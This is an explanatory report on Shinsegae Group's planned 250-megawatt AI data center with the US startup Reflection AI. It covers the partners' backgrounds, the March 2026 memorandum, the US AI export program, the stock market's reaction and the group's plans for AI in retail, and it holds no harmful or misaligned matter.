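# Shinsegae Group and Reflection AI's planned AI data center in South Korea

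## Shinsegae, Reflection AI and AI data centers before March 2026

Shinsegae Group is a South Korean retail conglomerate, known at home for its department stores and E-mart hypermarkets. Reflection AI is a US startup, backed by the chipmaker Nvidia, that develops AI models. On March 16, 2026, in San Francisco, the two signed a memorandum of understanding to build a 250-megawatt AI data center in South Korea, which would put it among the largest in the country. They planned to set up a joint venture within the year. BizHanKook pointed out at the time, in *Shinsegae's Bet on AI Infrastructure*, that the site, power supply, permits and financing would probably be worked out only after that.

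A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a signed statement of intent. It usually obliges neither side to build or pay for anything, although some clauses, such as those on confidentiality, can be binding. A joint venture is a company that two partners own together to carry out a project, sharing its costs, risks and any profit. In March the partners signed only the memorandum. Oladimeji (2026), in *Shinsegae Group, Reflection AI to Build 250MW AI Data Center*, wrote that they intended to form the joint venture.

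### Shinsegae Group

Shinsegae was part of Samsung for decades. Its original store in Seoul was a branch of the Japanese department store Mitsukoshi before Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-chul, acquired it. Shinsegae announced its separation from Samsung Group in 1991 and completed it in 1997, according to The Korea Times' *Emart, Shinsegae to become separate entities* (2024). The article put the group's assets at over 62 trillion won and ranked it 11th among Korean conglomerates. Lee's daughter, Lee Myung-hee, is Shinsegae's general chairwoman. Her son Chung Yong-jin, who signed the deal with Reflection AI, has been group chairman since March 2024. Chung is a cousin of Jay Y. Lee, the chairman of Samsung Electronics.

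The family has been splitting the group in two, and on October 30, 2024 the group formally divided its business between Chung Yong-jin and his younger sister, Chung Yoo-kyung. She took charge of the department stores, the duty-free shops and the fashion and beauty business, under the company Shinsegae Inc., according to KED Global's *Shinsegae Group splits E-Mart, department store with executive reshuffles* (2024). Chung Yong-jin kept E-mart, Korea's largest hypermarket chain, and its related companies: the online shops SSG.com and Gmarket, the convenience chain E-mart24, the Korean Starbucks business, a food company, a hotel company and the property developer Shinsegae Property. In February 2025 he bought his mother's 10 percent of E-mart for 225.1 billion won (then $156 million) of his own money, raising his stake to 28.56 percent, according to The Korea Times' *Shinsegae chairman ups stake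 in discount outlet unit* (2025).

The group is still legally one. South Korea's Fair Trade Commission must approve any separation between relatives, and its rules require cross-shareholdings in unlisted companies to fall below 10 percent. In August 2026, E-mart held 65.11 percent of SSG.com and Shinsegae Inc. held the other 34.89 percent, according to Money Today's *Speed of separation between Jung Yong-jin and Jung Yu-kyung groups* (2026); the SSG.com board had just approved a plan to split that company in two, which observers saw as preparation for the group's final separation.

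The data center deal carries the name of the whole group, but Chung Yong-jin runs only the E-mart side of it. E-mart's accounts are therefore a better guide than the group's total assets to what the Korean partner can afford. In 2025 E-mart had consolidated revenue of 28.97 trillion won and an operating profit of 322.5 billion won, according to BizHanKook. That is a margin of about 1.1 percent, in a business where online rivals have been taking customers.

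Two smaller companies in the group have skills needed for a data center. Shinsegae Property develops and runs Starfield, a chain of large shopping malls, so it has experience buying land, obtaining permits and managing big construction projects. In June 2026 Chung became chief executive of both Shinsegae Property and E-mart, and his duties included supporting the search for a data center site, according to Inside Retail Asia's *Shinsegae chairman steps into frontline leadership at E-Mart and property arm* (2026).

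The other is Shinsegae I&C, the group's IT company, founded in April 1997 and listed on the Korean stock exchange since 2006. It supplies checkout systems, software and cloud services to the group's shops and to outside customers. It had been running data centers for two decades when the group signed with Reflection AI. Shinsegae I&C's *Sustainability Report 2022* (2023) dates the first, in the Guro district of Seoul, to 2004 and a newer one in Gimpo, west of the capital, to 2019. The Gimpo building draws power from two substations over dedicated lines. If both fail, batteries carry the load until generators start, which takes less than a minute. Its customers include E-mart, Shinsegae Department Store, Starbucks and Adidas, according to Data Center Map's *Shinsegae I&C Data Center*.

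Neither that listing nor Shinsegae I&C's own web page, *Data Center*, gives the Gimpo center's capacity in megawatts, but the company's balance sheet suggests an upper limit. Shinsegae I&C had total assets of 483 billion won at the end of 2022. A 100-megawatt data center in Yongin, south of Seoul, had a total project value of 1.3 trillion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *64MW IT Load and 100MW Power Receiving Capacity Secured*. Unless someone else owns most of the Gimpo building, it must be well below 100 megawatts, and the planned AI center would be at least several times its size.

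Shinsegae I&C had also begun to sell AI-related services. In February 2026, a month before the signing, it launched Sparos One, a subscription cloud service for companies that want to build AI platforms. Its share price jumped when news of the data center project broke, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Shinsegae I&C Soars Over 23%*, evidently because investors expected the company to gain from the project.

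### Reflection AI

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou founded Reflection AI in 2024 after leaving the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Antonoglou, the chief technology officer, had been one of DeepMind's founding engineers and worked on AlphaGo, the program that defeated some of the world's best players of the board game Go. Laskin, the chief executive, helped develop the training process for Gemini, Google's family of large language models, and Antonoglou worked on its post-training, the stage in which developers improve a finished model's answers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Superintelligence startup Reflection AI launches with $130M in funding* (2025).

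Reflection AI came into public view on March 7, 2025, with $130 million from two funding rounds. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-DeepMind Researchers’ New Startup Aims for Superintelligence* (2025) reported a $25 million seed round led by the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and CRV, and a $105 million Series A round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and CRV. Nvidia's venture capital arm reportedly also invested. SiliconANGLE put the valuation at $555 million, while Reuters later cited $545 million, from the data firm PitchBook.

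At that point Reflection AI had no announced plan to supply models to governments or to fill data centers abroad. Its stated goal was "superintelligence", which it defined as a system able to do most work that involves a computer, and it planned to get there by building programs that write software on their own. Its first product, Asimov, was a more modest tool, released on July 16, 2025, that answers engineers' questions about large bodies of code. Reflection AI's *Introducing Asimov* explains that a set of small agents searches the code, design documents and team chat history for relevant passages, and a larger reasoning model combines their findings into one answer. In the company's own blind test, maintainers of large open-source projects preferred Asimov's answers to those of rival products 60 to 80 percent of the time. SiliconANGLE's *Reflection AI’s autonomous coding agent Asimov learns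 from more than just code* (2025) reported that Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the idea promising but unproven and worried about software that reads colleagues' private messages.

Asimov ran on other developers' open models, which Reflection AI had trained further, according to The Decoder's *Reflection unveils Asimov*. Its use of those models matters more for the Korean project than its test scores do. The startup had not yet released a large model of its own.

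In October 2025, Reflection AI announced in *Building Frontier Open Intelligence* that it had raised $2 billion and would build general-purpose open models, using the training system it had developed for coding. These are open-weight models, which means the developer publishes their weights, or parameters, the billions of numbers adjusted during training to improve a model's outputs. Anyone with suitable computers can then download, run and alter the model. Customers of a closed model can only send requests to a service that the developer controls. Press reports often loosely call open-weight models "open source", although the developer may still keep the training data and code private.

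Reflection AI argued for the change by saying that a handful of closed laboratories would otherwise control the technology on which everything else runs. There was also a commercial opening, as Chinese companies such as DeepSeek were strong in open models. Some investors called Reflection AI the "DeepSeek of the West". Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) attributed the label to The Wall Street Journal.

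The October round valued the company at $8 billion, nearly fifteen times the PitchBook figure for its March round. Biswas (2025), in *Nvidia-backed Reflection AI raises $2 billion in funding*, named among the investors the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the bank Citi and 1789 Capital, a private equity firm in which Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. Accounts conflict on whether Nvidia led the round. SiliconANGLE's *Reflection AI lands $2B at $8B valuation* (2025) and Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Reflection AI on the round, said it did, but Reuters issued a correction to remove its statement that Nvidia was a lead investor. By June 2026 Nvidia, whose chips Reflection AI planned to order for the Korean data center, had invested $800 million in the company, according to Axios.

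In March 2026, two more valuations were reported from funding talks that had not yet closed. DigitalToday, citing the Financial Times, reported talks at a target valuation of $20 billion. *Nvidia-backed Reflection AI eyes $25 billion valuation, WSJ reports* (Khanna, 2026) relayed a March 25 Wall Street Journal report that the company was in talks to raise $2.5 billion at a $25 billion valuation. When Chung and Laskin signed, the company's last completed round was still the one in October, at $8 billion. Its models were also unfinished, and Axios described the company as still training them in June.

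Open weights allow the partners to present the project as "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can run and control on its own soil. A Korean operator with the weights on its own machines could keep running the model even if the developer closed or changed its service. People disagree about what else sovereignty requires. The data center would be in South Korea, but its chips and model would come from American companies.

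### What an AI data center does

A data center is a building full of computers and the equipment that powers, cools and connects them. The computers sit in racks, metal cabinets usually about as tall as a person. In South Korea, data center operators have mostly worked like landlords. They provide the space, electricity, cooling and security, tenants install their own servers, and the operators' main income is rent, according to *한국 AI 데이터센터 산업의 현재와 투자 방향*, a presentation by 서 (2026) for the accounting firm Samil PwC.

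GPUs (graphics processing units) do most of the work in an AI data center. These chips carry out a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia developed them for video games, but they also suit AI, which consists largely of multiplying long tables of numbers. During training, thousands of GPUs work together for weeks or months to set a model's weights. During inference, GPUs use those weights to answer users' questions. Nearly all the electricity that enters the chips becomes heat, which the building has to remove.

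An AI data center differs physically from an ordinary one mainly in how much power goes into each rack. A conventional facility that opened in Gwacheon, near Seoul, in 2024 supplies at most 5.8 kilowatts per rack, according to Data Center Map's *KINX Gwacheon IDC (GC)*. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs that went on sale at about the same time, draws roughly 120 kilowatts, about 20 times as much in a similar floor space.

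Air can cool the first kind of rack. At the Korean company NHN Cloud's center in Pangyo, separate aisles keep cold and hot air from mixing in the server room, and rooftop units cool the incoming air by spraying water. The Asia Business Daily's *Mega-Apartment Complexes Housing Servers* gives the target temperature as 18 to 27 degrees Celsius. Fans cannot move enough air to cool a 120-kilowatt rack, so pumps push liquid through metal plates on the chips, and pipes carry the heat out of the room. This requires plumbing at every rack, and often stronger floors and heavier electrical equipment, so old data centers are hard to convert for the newest GPUs. Shinsegae I&C's Gimpo center relies on outside air for much of its cooling. Its staff know how to keep servers powered without interruption, but the company's published description of the building does not mention experience with liquid-cooled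 racks.

Developers state the size of a data center in megawatts (MW), which measure the rate of electricity use. One megawatt can light 10,000 100-watt bulbs at once, an illustration LG (2022) used for the Yongin center, so 250 MW could light 2.5 million. Megawatt-hours (MWh) measure the amount of electricity used. A center that draws 250 MW uses 250 MWh in one hour and 2.19 million MWh if it runs at that level for all 8,760 hours of a year. Calling 250 MW an "annual capacity" therefore confuses the two units, because megawatts do not measure the amount used over a year.

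It is also unclear how much computing 250 MW represents, because some developers count all the power a site can receive from the grid and others count only the power that reaches the computers. BizHanKook and DigitalToday both reported the 250 MW figure in March without specifying which it was. The Yongin center can receive 100 MW, of which 64 MW is for computers and the rest covers cooling, losses and reserve. Engineers express the overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total electricity a site uses divided by what its computers use. Shinsegae I&C gives a PUE of 1.4 or less for Gimpo. At 1.4, a site drawing 250 MW would have about 179 MW for its computers, while 250 MW of computers would need a supply of 350 MW.

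## The agreement of March 2026 and what each partner contributes

The contacts that led to the deal go back at least to December 2025, when Chung attended a Christmas dinner hosted by US Vice President JD Vance and met American business leaders. Laskin visited him in Florida to propose that their companies work together, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Shinsegae Group to Build Korea's Largest AI Data Center*. They discussed how Shinsegae might use Reflection AI's agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks without constant human instructions, in its main businesses. Three months later they signed a memorandum for a much larger project, a data center that would sell computing and AI services to customers across South Korea.

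### The signing and the published terms

The signing ceremony took place at the National AI Center in San Francisco, which the US Department of Commerce had opened the same day. The department later replaced "AI" in the center's name with "SI", for "super intelligence". *National SI Center* (2026), a page from the department's International Trade Administration, calls the center the "primary national gateway" for exporting American AI technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attended the opening and then the signing, where he called the partnership "a historic milestone" for the Korean government, businesses and customers and promised active support. Only the two companies signed the memorandum.

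Most public information about the agreement's terms comes from a joint press release, Reflection AI's *Reflection and Shinsegae Group to Build Korean Sovereign AI Factory* (2026). The partners described the memorandum as an agreement to build a "sovereign AI cloud", computing that Korean companies and government agencies would rent over a network instead of buying their own machines. They would build the 250-megawatt data center, which they call an "AI factory", in phases and run Reflection AI's open-weight models there on Nvidia GPUs. They did not give a size for the first phase, an opening date or a price.

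The release does not mention a joint venture either, but The Korea Times' *Shinsegae teams up with US tech firm* (2026) reported that both companies had agreed to set one up by the end of the year. 최 (2026) reported the same in *신세계, 미국 정부 AI 수출 1호..국내 최대 규모 AI 데이터 센터 건립*, which closely follows Shinsegae's own account.

### Who does what

The release divides the work fairly clearly, and other accounts mostly agree with it. They differ on who will operate the center.

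| Task | Partner | Where accounts agree or differ |
|---|---|---|
| Land and building | Shinsegae | Joint release; Oladimeji agrees |
| Electricity and permits | Shinsegae | Joint release |
| Financing | Shinsegae | Joint release; the Wall Street Journal agrees, according to DigitalToday |
| GPUs | Reflection AI, from Nvidia | Accounts agree on the supplier but do not state who pays |
| AI models | Reflection AI | Joint release; American press reports add special Korean-language models, according to DigitalToday |
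| Engineering | Reflection AI | Joint release |
| Operation | Unsettled | Reflection AI, according to Oladimeji; both partners, according to The Asia Business Daily and DigitalToday; the joint release does not assign it |

Shinsegae's work comes first because Reflection AI cannot install anything until there is a building with a power supply. Most of the work that could delay the project early on therefore falls to Shinsegae. Shinsegae Property has done similar work for shopping malls, although a mall needs far less electricity.

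Financing is probably the most demanding of these tasks. The release's phrase "secure" financing can mean paying from one's own funds, borrowing, or finding other investors. The Wall Street Journal described the project as worth billions of dollars. E-mart's operating profit in 2025 was only about $215 million, so much of the money would have to come from outside the group.

It is also unclear whether Shinsegae's financing has to cover the chips. GPUs usually cost more than the building that houses them. The partners listed chips among the things Reflection AI would "provide", which could mean that Reflection AI will buy them and count them as its investment in the joint venture. It could also mean that Reflection AI will only arrange the order, and the joint venture will pay with money Shinsegae raised. In that case, Shinsegae would carry nearly all the financial risk, while Reflection AI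 would contribute mainly software and staff.

The disagreement over who will operate the center may be smaller than it looks. A joint venture could own and run the center in both partners' names while Reflection AI's engineers looked after the servers, which would make each account partly right. The contract would still have to state who answers to customers when the service fails, who sets prices, and how the partners divide the income.

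### The supply of Nvidia chips

Shinsegae said access to GPUs made a project of this size possible. According to 최, Reflection AI had arranged for Nvidia to supply the chips for the Korean center, and The Asia Business Daily reported that the collaboration became possible after Reflection AI secured a supply deal. The Korea Times was more cautious, writing that Reflection AI "will source" its GPUs from Nvidia. The partners' joint release said only that the center would use Nvidia's GPUs. None of these accounts gives the number of chips, the model or a delivery date, and Nvidia did not sign the memorandum.

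최's article also treats Nvidia's investment in Reflection AI as a sign that supply will go smoothly. Nvidia has a reason to help, since it gains from selling the chips and from any rise in the value of its stake. But an investment does not oblige a chipmaker to deliver by a particular date, and a large order needs a purchase contract and a buyer who can pay. Until the partners settle who that buyer is, the supply depends on Reflection AI's relationship with Nvidia and whatever the two have agreed privately.

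The only indication of how many chips the project would use comes from late March, when DigitalToday, summarizing American press reports, wrote that Reflection AI had signed a "contract" with Shinsegae to build a model specialized in Korean, and that the project would run on "thousands" of Nvidia chips. In racks like the GB200 NVL72, 10,000 GPUs would draw about 17 MW, so thousands of chips might fill a first phase but not a 250-MW site. "Contract" is probably a loose term for the memorandum. The companies' joint release does not mention a separate, binding contract for a Korean model.

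### What the partners left open

Published reports do not give each company's share of the joint venture. The majority owner would normally control the company and include its debts in its own accounts. E-mart has a thin profit margin, so a majority stake in a heavily indebted data center company could change how lenders view its whole business. A minority stake would be safer, but Shinsegae would have less say over a project for which it had found the land and the money.

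The partners also announced no sum that either must pay and no penalty for walking away. That is normal at this stage.

The partners named no customers, and the release refers only generally to Korean "enterprises and agencies". Lenders to data centers usually want long leases or service contracts before they commit, because a building full of GPUs loses value quickly if nobody rents them. Shinsegae's own businesses are the obvious first users. *How Shinsegae chief is retooling a retail giant* (No, 2026) reported in November that industry officials expected affiliates across the group to join in. But retail software alone is unlikely to use 250 MW, so most of the income would have to come from other companies or the government. Many of those companies compete with Shinsegae or already rent from an established cloud provider.

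### The American AI Exports Program

Lutnick came to the signing because his department runs a program to sell American AI abroad. President Donald Trump started it in July 2025 with Executive Order 14320, which directs the Department of Commerce to promote exports of "full-stack" AI packages, meaning American products for every layer that an AI service needs. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) lists these layers as AI computer hardware, data center storage, models, cybersecurity measures and applications for particular industries.

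American companies apply in groups, which the department calls consortia. A "pre-set" consortium must cover every layer and keep a standing offer that US officials can present to any friendly country. An "on-demand" consortium forms around one deal and must supply only the layers that deal requires. The Secretary of Commerce selects the consortia after consulting the departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. There is no fixed scoring system, and when applications opened, Axios' *U.S. kicks off push to sell AI abroad* (2026) noted that it was not yet clear how officials would choose.

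US diplomats may lobby the foreign government on behalf of a selected consortium, and officials may give priority to its applications for export licenses, which the United States requires for some sales of advanced chips. The department says the consortium also gets priority access to federal credit programs, but the law firm Pillsbury describes this benefit more narrowly, as referrals to financing agencies that still apply their own rules. Pillsbury cites the example of ExportAI, an initiative that the Export-Import Bank of the United States launched in May 2026. The bank can lend to foreign buyers of American goods or guarantee their loans, so its support could be valuable to Shinsegae, which has to find the financing. The March announcements do not mention any US loan or guarantee for the Korean center.

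Shinsegae called its partnership the program's first representative case, and Korean newspapers repeated the claim, sometimes shortening it to the "first" case. This can be true only in a loose sense. On March 16, the day the partners signed, the department announced that it would begin taking applications on April 1, so no consortium could have been selected yet. The department's announcement does not mention Shinsegae or Reflection AI, and the partners' joint release does not mention the program.

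The Trump administration hailed the project as a win for its export program, according to The Star's *US touts S. Korea data centre deal as win* (2026). When applications opened two weeks later, officials told Axios that the deal was one example of how such arrangements could work. The Korean project was therefore the first that Washington publicly held up as a model for the program, though this does not mean it was the first to be formally approved.

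Formal approvals came eight months later. Companies had submitted 78 applications by the June 30 deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department named the first 33 packages on November 16, under the new name American SI Exports Program. The department planned to open applications for the on-demand route on November 30. That route suits a single data center in one country better than the pre-set route does, so the Korean project could still seek formal status as an on-demand deal.

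It is hard to tell how much the program contributed to the Korean deal. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in June, in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, that the program could become a way of approving deals that companies would make anyway. The Shinsegae deal lends some support to this worry because Laskin approached Chung months before anyone could apply for the program's benefits. But the executive order was already in force when they met, and both men may have expected official favor to make chips and loans easier to get.

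The program also complicates the partners' talk of sovereignty. In the joint release, Laskin promised infrastructure that South Korea could "control, audit and evolve on its own terms". He also told the Wall Street Journal that open models are "a Trojan horse" that brings in chips, software and applications, and that the company was working to keep other countries from depending on Chinese infrastructure, DigitalToday reported. The two statements are partly compatible. Open weights would give a Korean operator control of the model it already had, but the operator would still need American suppliers for new chips and the model's next version. US officials told Axios that foreign partners in the program could keep control of their data and infrastructure.

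### Support from Seoul and Washington

The partners wrote in their joint release that both governments supported the agreement. Lutnick's presence and promise are evidence of this for the United States. For South Korea, the release names no ministry, official, subsidy, site or purchase, and the photograph Shinsegae distributed shows Lutnick with two executives from each company but no Korean official. Shinsegae argued that open-weight models fit South Korea's policy of promoting sovereign AI and its goal of becoming one of the world's top three AI powers, but this does not show that the government is funding the project.

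Shinsegae's announced plans also suggest that the South Korean government had committed little. The company planned to consult the relevant agencies and local governments after setting up the joint venture, according to 최. Those talks would cover much of what the project needs from the state, including permits.

The US government kept up its public backing through the summer. Besides the export program, it leads Pax Silica, an economic security partnership among allied countries that aims to strengthen supply chains for AI and other strategic technologies. In August 2026, the State Department launched a program to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) links the program to Pax Silica.

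On September 3 Chung attended the launch of Foundry School, another Pax Silica initiative, in Washington at the invitation of Vance and the State Department. The US government developed the school with Stanford University to train engineers, entrepreneurs and managers for advanced manufacturing. The school has no direct part in the data center, but at the launch Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, called Shinsegae's partnership with Reflection AI an important milestone in cooperation between the United States and South Korea, according to Lee (2026), in *Shinsegae chairman joins US AI supply chain push in Washington*. Laskin thanked Chung during a panel discussion. The guests included Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the chief executives of Micron, a memory chip maker, and Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories.

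The event showed that a second US department was now promoting the project. Lee reported no new money, license or contract from it, and the companies were still working on the joint venture and looking for a site.

### The stock market's reaction

On March 17, the first trading day in Seoul after the signing, shares in Shinsegae I&C, the group's IT company, closed at the Korean exchange's upper price limit, which caps a one-day rise at 30 percent. At 9:15 the next morning they were at 27,950 won, up another 23.67 percent, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Shinsegae I&C Soars Over 23% on News of Entry*. The shares had therefore traded at roughly 17,400 won before the news and gained about 60 percent in little more than one trading day.

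The March 18 price was quoted early in the morning, and shares that jump on news often lose part of the gain. Buyers were also guessing about Shinsegae I&C's role. Its experience with data centers makes it a natural candidate to help build or run the new one, but the partners did not name it in their joint release. If the joint venture hires Reflection AI to operate the equipment, Shinsegae I&C may get less work than buyers expected.

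## Why a retailer wants a data center, and the retail plan of April 2026

When Shinsegae signed the memorandum in March, it said it wanted the data center to provide a new source of growth, to sell AI computing to companies and government agencies, and to use AI throughout its own shops. Chung said future industries without AI "will not be able to survive", DigitalToday reported.

Only selling computing to others requires a 250 MW data center. E-mart could look for growth in other businesses, and it could rent the AI for its shops.

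### The pressure on E-mart

E-mart's revenue fell by 0.2 percent in 2025, according to BizHanKook, while its operating profit rose nearly sevenfold from about 47 billion won the year before. Selling more groceries would add little to profit, because at the 2025 margin of 1.1 percent, E-mart would have to increase sales by nearly a third, or about 9 trillion won, to earn another 100 billion won.

Much of the growth in Korean retail has gone to Coupang, an online retailer that delivers from its own warehouses, often by the next morning. Coupang passed E-mart in annual revenue in 2023 and reported about 41 trillion won for 2024, over 40 percent more than E-mart. Coupang's total includes some business abroad.

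E-mart is still spending heavily to compete online. On October 29, 2026, it disclosed that it would invest another 287 billion won in Apollo Korea to make its online marketplace, Gmarket, more competitive, according to 이데일리's *이마트, G마켓 경쟁력 강화 위해 2870억원 출자* (2026). That is nearly 90% of E-mart's 2025 operating profit.

The department stores, which Chung's sister runs, are in better shape. In the first nine months of 2026, E-mart had four times the sales of Shinsegae Inc., the department store company, but only a third of its operating profit, according to *계열분리 앞둔 정용진 회장* (선, 2026). Shinsegae Inc. therefore earned about twelve times as much operating profit per won of sales. Part of the gap probably comes from accounting, since department stores often count only their commission as sales when brands sell goods in their space. Even so, Chung is keeping the E-mart half of the group, which has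 thinner margins.

These figures explain why Chung wants a business outside retail, but not why he would choose a data center over his other options. *정용진의 '12조 베팅', AI·콘텐츠·호텔로* (김, 2026) described a "12 trillion won bet" that also includes entertainment and luxury hotels, with E-mart's finances as the test. According to No, Shinsegae Property formed a $500 million joint venture with the US developer OKO Group in July. The data center has to compete with these projects for money and Chung's attention.

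### Selling AI to companies and government

Shinsegae says it wants to become an "AI cloud provider", which could mean selling several things. A university might rent GPUs by the hour and run its own software on them. A bank might pay for answers from a Reflection AI model running in the center, and a hospital might order a finished program built around its records. Finished programs can bring in more money per GPU, but building them requires engineers who understand the customer's work.

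The partners' main selling point is control, which could matter a lot to a ministry or bank that cannot send its records to a foreign service. But a Korean telecom company or cloud provider could also run open-weight models, so control does not explain why such a customer would buy from Shinsegae.

BizHanKook argued that the project extends what Shinsegae I&C, the group's IT company, already does. Besides the Sparos One cloud service, the company announced plans in 2025 for AI Hub, a platform that would use several language models to help employees with their work. It therefore has staff who know how to sell and support such services. But finding enough customers to fill 250 MW is a much bigger job than finding customers for a subscription service.

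Amazon is the obvious precedent for a retailer that sells computing. It had spent years writing software for its own online shop before it launched its main cloud services in 2006, and it could add machines as customers arrived. Shinsegae would start with a property and retail business, and would depend on Reflection AI for models and chips. Building in phases would let Shinsegae add capacity gradually, as Amazon did, if it waits for customers before paying for each new phase.

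### The agreement of April 17

On April 17, 2026, a month after the signing, Shinsegae and Reflection AI announced that they would also bring AI into the group's retail business. According to The Asia Business Daily, they named six areas: product sourcing, ordering, pricing, logistics, inventory management and customer management. The companies did not describe a system for each area. The right-hand column below uses strawberries, which spoil quickly, to illustrate the kind of decision involved.

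| Area | A decision about strawberries |
|---|---|
| Sourcing | Which farms to buy from, and at what price |
| Ordering | How many packs each store needs for Saturday |
| Pricing | When to cut the price of packs that are about to spoil |
| Logistics | Which truck carries them, and in what order it visits the stores |
| Inventory management | How many packs are on the shelf, and how old they are |
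| Customer management | Which shoppers should get a coupon |

E-mart was to go first because it handles more products and customers than any other company in the group. Its working group planned to meet Reflection AI's staff in South Korea at the end of April, and Laskin was to hold workshops there with Shinsegae's executives. A month after announcing the country's largest AI data center, the partners were still working out its business model, which the executives also expected to discuss in more detail.

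The announcement, as The Asia Business Daily and DigitalToday reported it, included no budget, no date for the first store and no targets, such as a cut in food waste. Shinsegae said it expected to offer customers the products they most wanted at "optimal prices", which are not necessarily lower prices.

### How AI would order strawberries

Ordering is the easiest of the six areas to illustrate with numbers. Suppose a store pays 6,000 won for a pack of strawberries, sells it for 10,000 won, and throws away any unsold packs at closing time. Each unsold pack costs the store 6,000 won, and each pack it runs short costs it 4,000 won in missed profit.

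A forecasting program uses past sales, the weather, the price and the calendar to estimate the range of likely demand on Saturday. Here the average is 200 packs and the standard deviation, a measure of how far demand typically differs from the average, is 40.

The program then works out how many packs to order. One more pack is worth ordering as long as the expected gain from selling it exceeds the expected loss from throwing it away. The two are equal when the pack has a 60 percent chance of selling, because 0.6 × 4,000 won equals 0.4 × 6,000 won. If demand follows a bell curve, that happens at about 190 packs, a little below average demand, because a wasted pack costs more than a missed sale.

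If the store knew demand perfectly, it would earn 800,000 won a day on average. With this forecast, it earns about 155,000 won less. If a better program halved the standard deviation to 20 packs, the loss would fall to about 77,000 won. Such savings across thousands of products would be noticeable to a retailer with E-mart's thin margin. But large retailers have used forecasting software for decades, so E-mart would gain only from the new program's improvement over its present one.

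None of this takes much computing. A chain with 150 stores and 50,000 products in each would need 7.5 million forecasts a day, which a few ordinary servers could produce. A large language model, the kind of AI that Reflection AI develops, would be more useful for related tasks, such as reading a supplier's message about frost damage or explaining an unusual order to the buyer who has to approve it.

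### Shopping agents and the break with OpenAI

Shinsegae also wants its online shops to have shopping agents, programs that find products for a customer, pay for them and arrange delivery. A customer might ask for dinner for four without shellfish, for less than 40,000 won, delivered by six o'clock. The agent's language model turns the request into a list of ingredients and searches the catalog. It checks stock and delivery times, fills a basket and pays once the customer approves. To do this reliably, the agent needs live access to the shop's prices, stock and payment system.

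Retailers worry about AI agents because these agents may change where shopping starts. If customers begin with another company's chatbot, that company learns what they want and can influence which shop gets the order. A retailer with its own agent keeps that information but has to persuade customers to use the agent.

Shinsegae first turned to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Early in April it announced a memorandum with OpenAI for a ChatGPT-based service that would handle the purchase of any E-mart product, from search to delivery. It suspended the talks on April 17. A group official told The Asia Business Daily that the work might overlap with Reflection AI's and called the decision a matter of "selection and focus".

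There is a sensible argument for having one main partner, especially one whose open-weight models can run on machines Shinsegae controls. But the group gave up a route to ChatGPT's existing users while Reflection AI was still training its large model. Shinsegae also set aside its memorandum with OpenAI within weeks, which shows how little such a document can bind the group. Its data center deal with Reflection AI rests on a memorandum too.

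### The AI that E-mart already uses

E-mart was using AI in its stores by September 2026, according to *신동빈 'AX'·정용진 '동맹'…같은 듯 다른 AI 승부수* (구, 2026). A customer service platform covers all stores of E-mart and its warehouse-style chain, Traders, and the platform's chatbot has consistently resolved more than 50 percent of complaints quickly. At self-checkout tills, AI checks for items that customers failed to scan and for billing errors. Staff in product development, logistics and finance have AI agents that explain company rules, book meeting rooms and do some of the buyers' repetitive work.

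구 does not attribute any of these systems to Reflection AI, and says the companies were still pursuing the six-area plan. In November, seven months after the April announcement, a group official told No that "we intend to apply AI to E-mart", in delivery and in analyzing how customers shop.

E-mart has meanwhile bought AI for pricing, one of the six areas, from another supplier, the Korean company Corca. Before New Year, an E-mart merchandiser proposed a discount on beef bone broth, which Koreans use in the rice cake soup they eat for the holiday. Corca's software recommended against it. Sales rose sharply just before the holiday, and 이데일리's *이마트 프로모션 AI로 바꾼 코르카…이젠 기업 AX 공략* (2026) judged that the result was closer to what the software had predicted. This is weak evidence, since it covers one product and nobody knows how much more broth E-mart would have sold at a discount. But it shows that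 E-mart can use AI to set prices without Reflection AI or a new data center.

### Why not rent?

The main objection to the project is that a retailer can rent AI, paying only for what it uses and changing suppliers when a better model appears. If it builds a data center, it has to keep paying for the building and the chips whether or not anyone uses them.

By a rough calculation, Shinsegae's shops would need only a small part of the center. If its shopping agents handle 10 million requests a day, about one for every five people in South Korea, and the model writes 5,000 tokens (word fragments) for each, it would produce 50 billion tokens a day, or about 580,000 a second. At 1,000 tokens a second per GPU, that would take about 580 GPUs, or eight of the 72-GPU racks described earlier, drawing about 1 MW. Allowing five times as much for the busiest hours brings the total to 5 MW, or 2 percent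 of the planned capacity. These figures are guesses, and agents that reason at length would use more, but even five times this amount would fill only a tenth of the center.

So the business case depends on outside customers. Supporters reply that Shinsegae has land, construction experience and a guaranteed first customer in its own shops, all of which a newcomer would lack. BizHanKook wrote that the deal also gives Reflection AI a Korean client and a base for its business.

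Shinsegae's construction experience and land make it a plausible developer or landlord, though a site is useful only if it can get enough electricity. They are a weaker reason to take on the risk of owning GPUs, which lose value much faster than a building does. Shinsegae could leave that risk to a tenant by leasing the building to a cloud company, but the group has said it wants to be the cloud provider itself.

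The guaranteed in-house demand matters most at the beginning. If the first phase were 20 or 30 MW, Shinsegae's shops might fill a useful part of it, and a working service could help attract other customers. The shops would fill very little of the remaining 220 MW. Outsiders cannot judge how much of the first phase this demand would fill without knowing the size of that phase.

The April plan can start without the data center. Open-weight models also run on rented GPUs, so E-mart could test Reflection AI's software in a few stores long before the building is finished. A successful test would give the partners results to show potential customers. If the software did not improve on what E-mart already has, Shinsegae would find out before spending most of the money.

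### Lotte's different approach

Lotte, Shinsegae's main rival among Korea's traditional retail groups, is focusing on spreading AI through its existing businesses. In June 2026, its chairman, Shin Dong-bin, spent two days in a training course with about 50 chief executives of group companies, where he built an AI agent himself. Shin called the change a matter of survival, according to 구.

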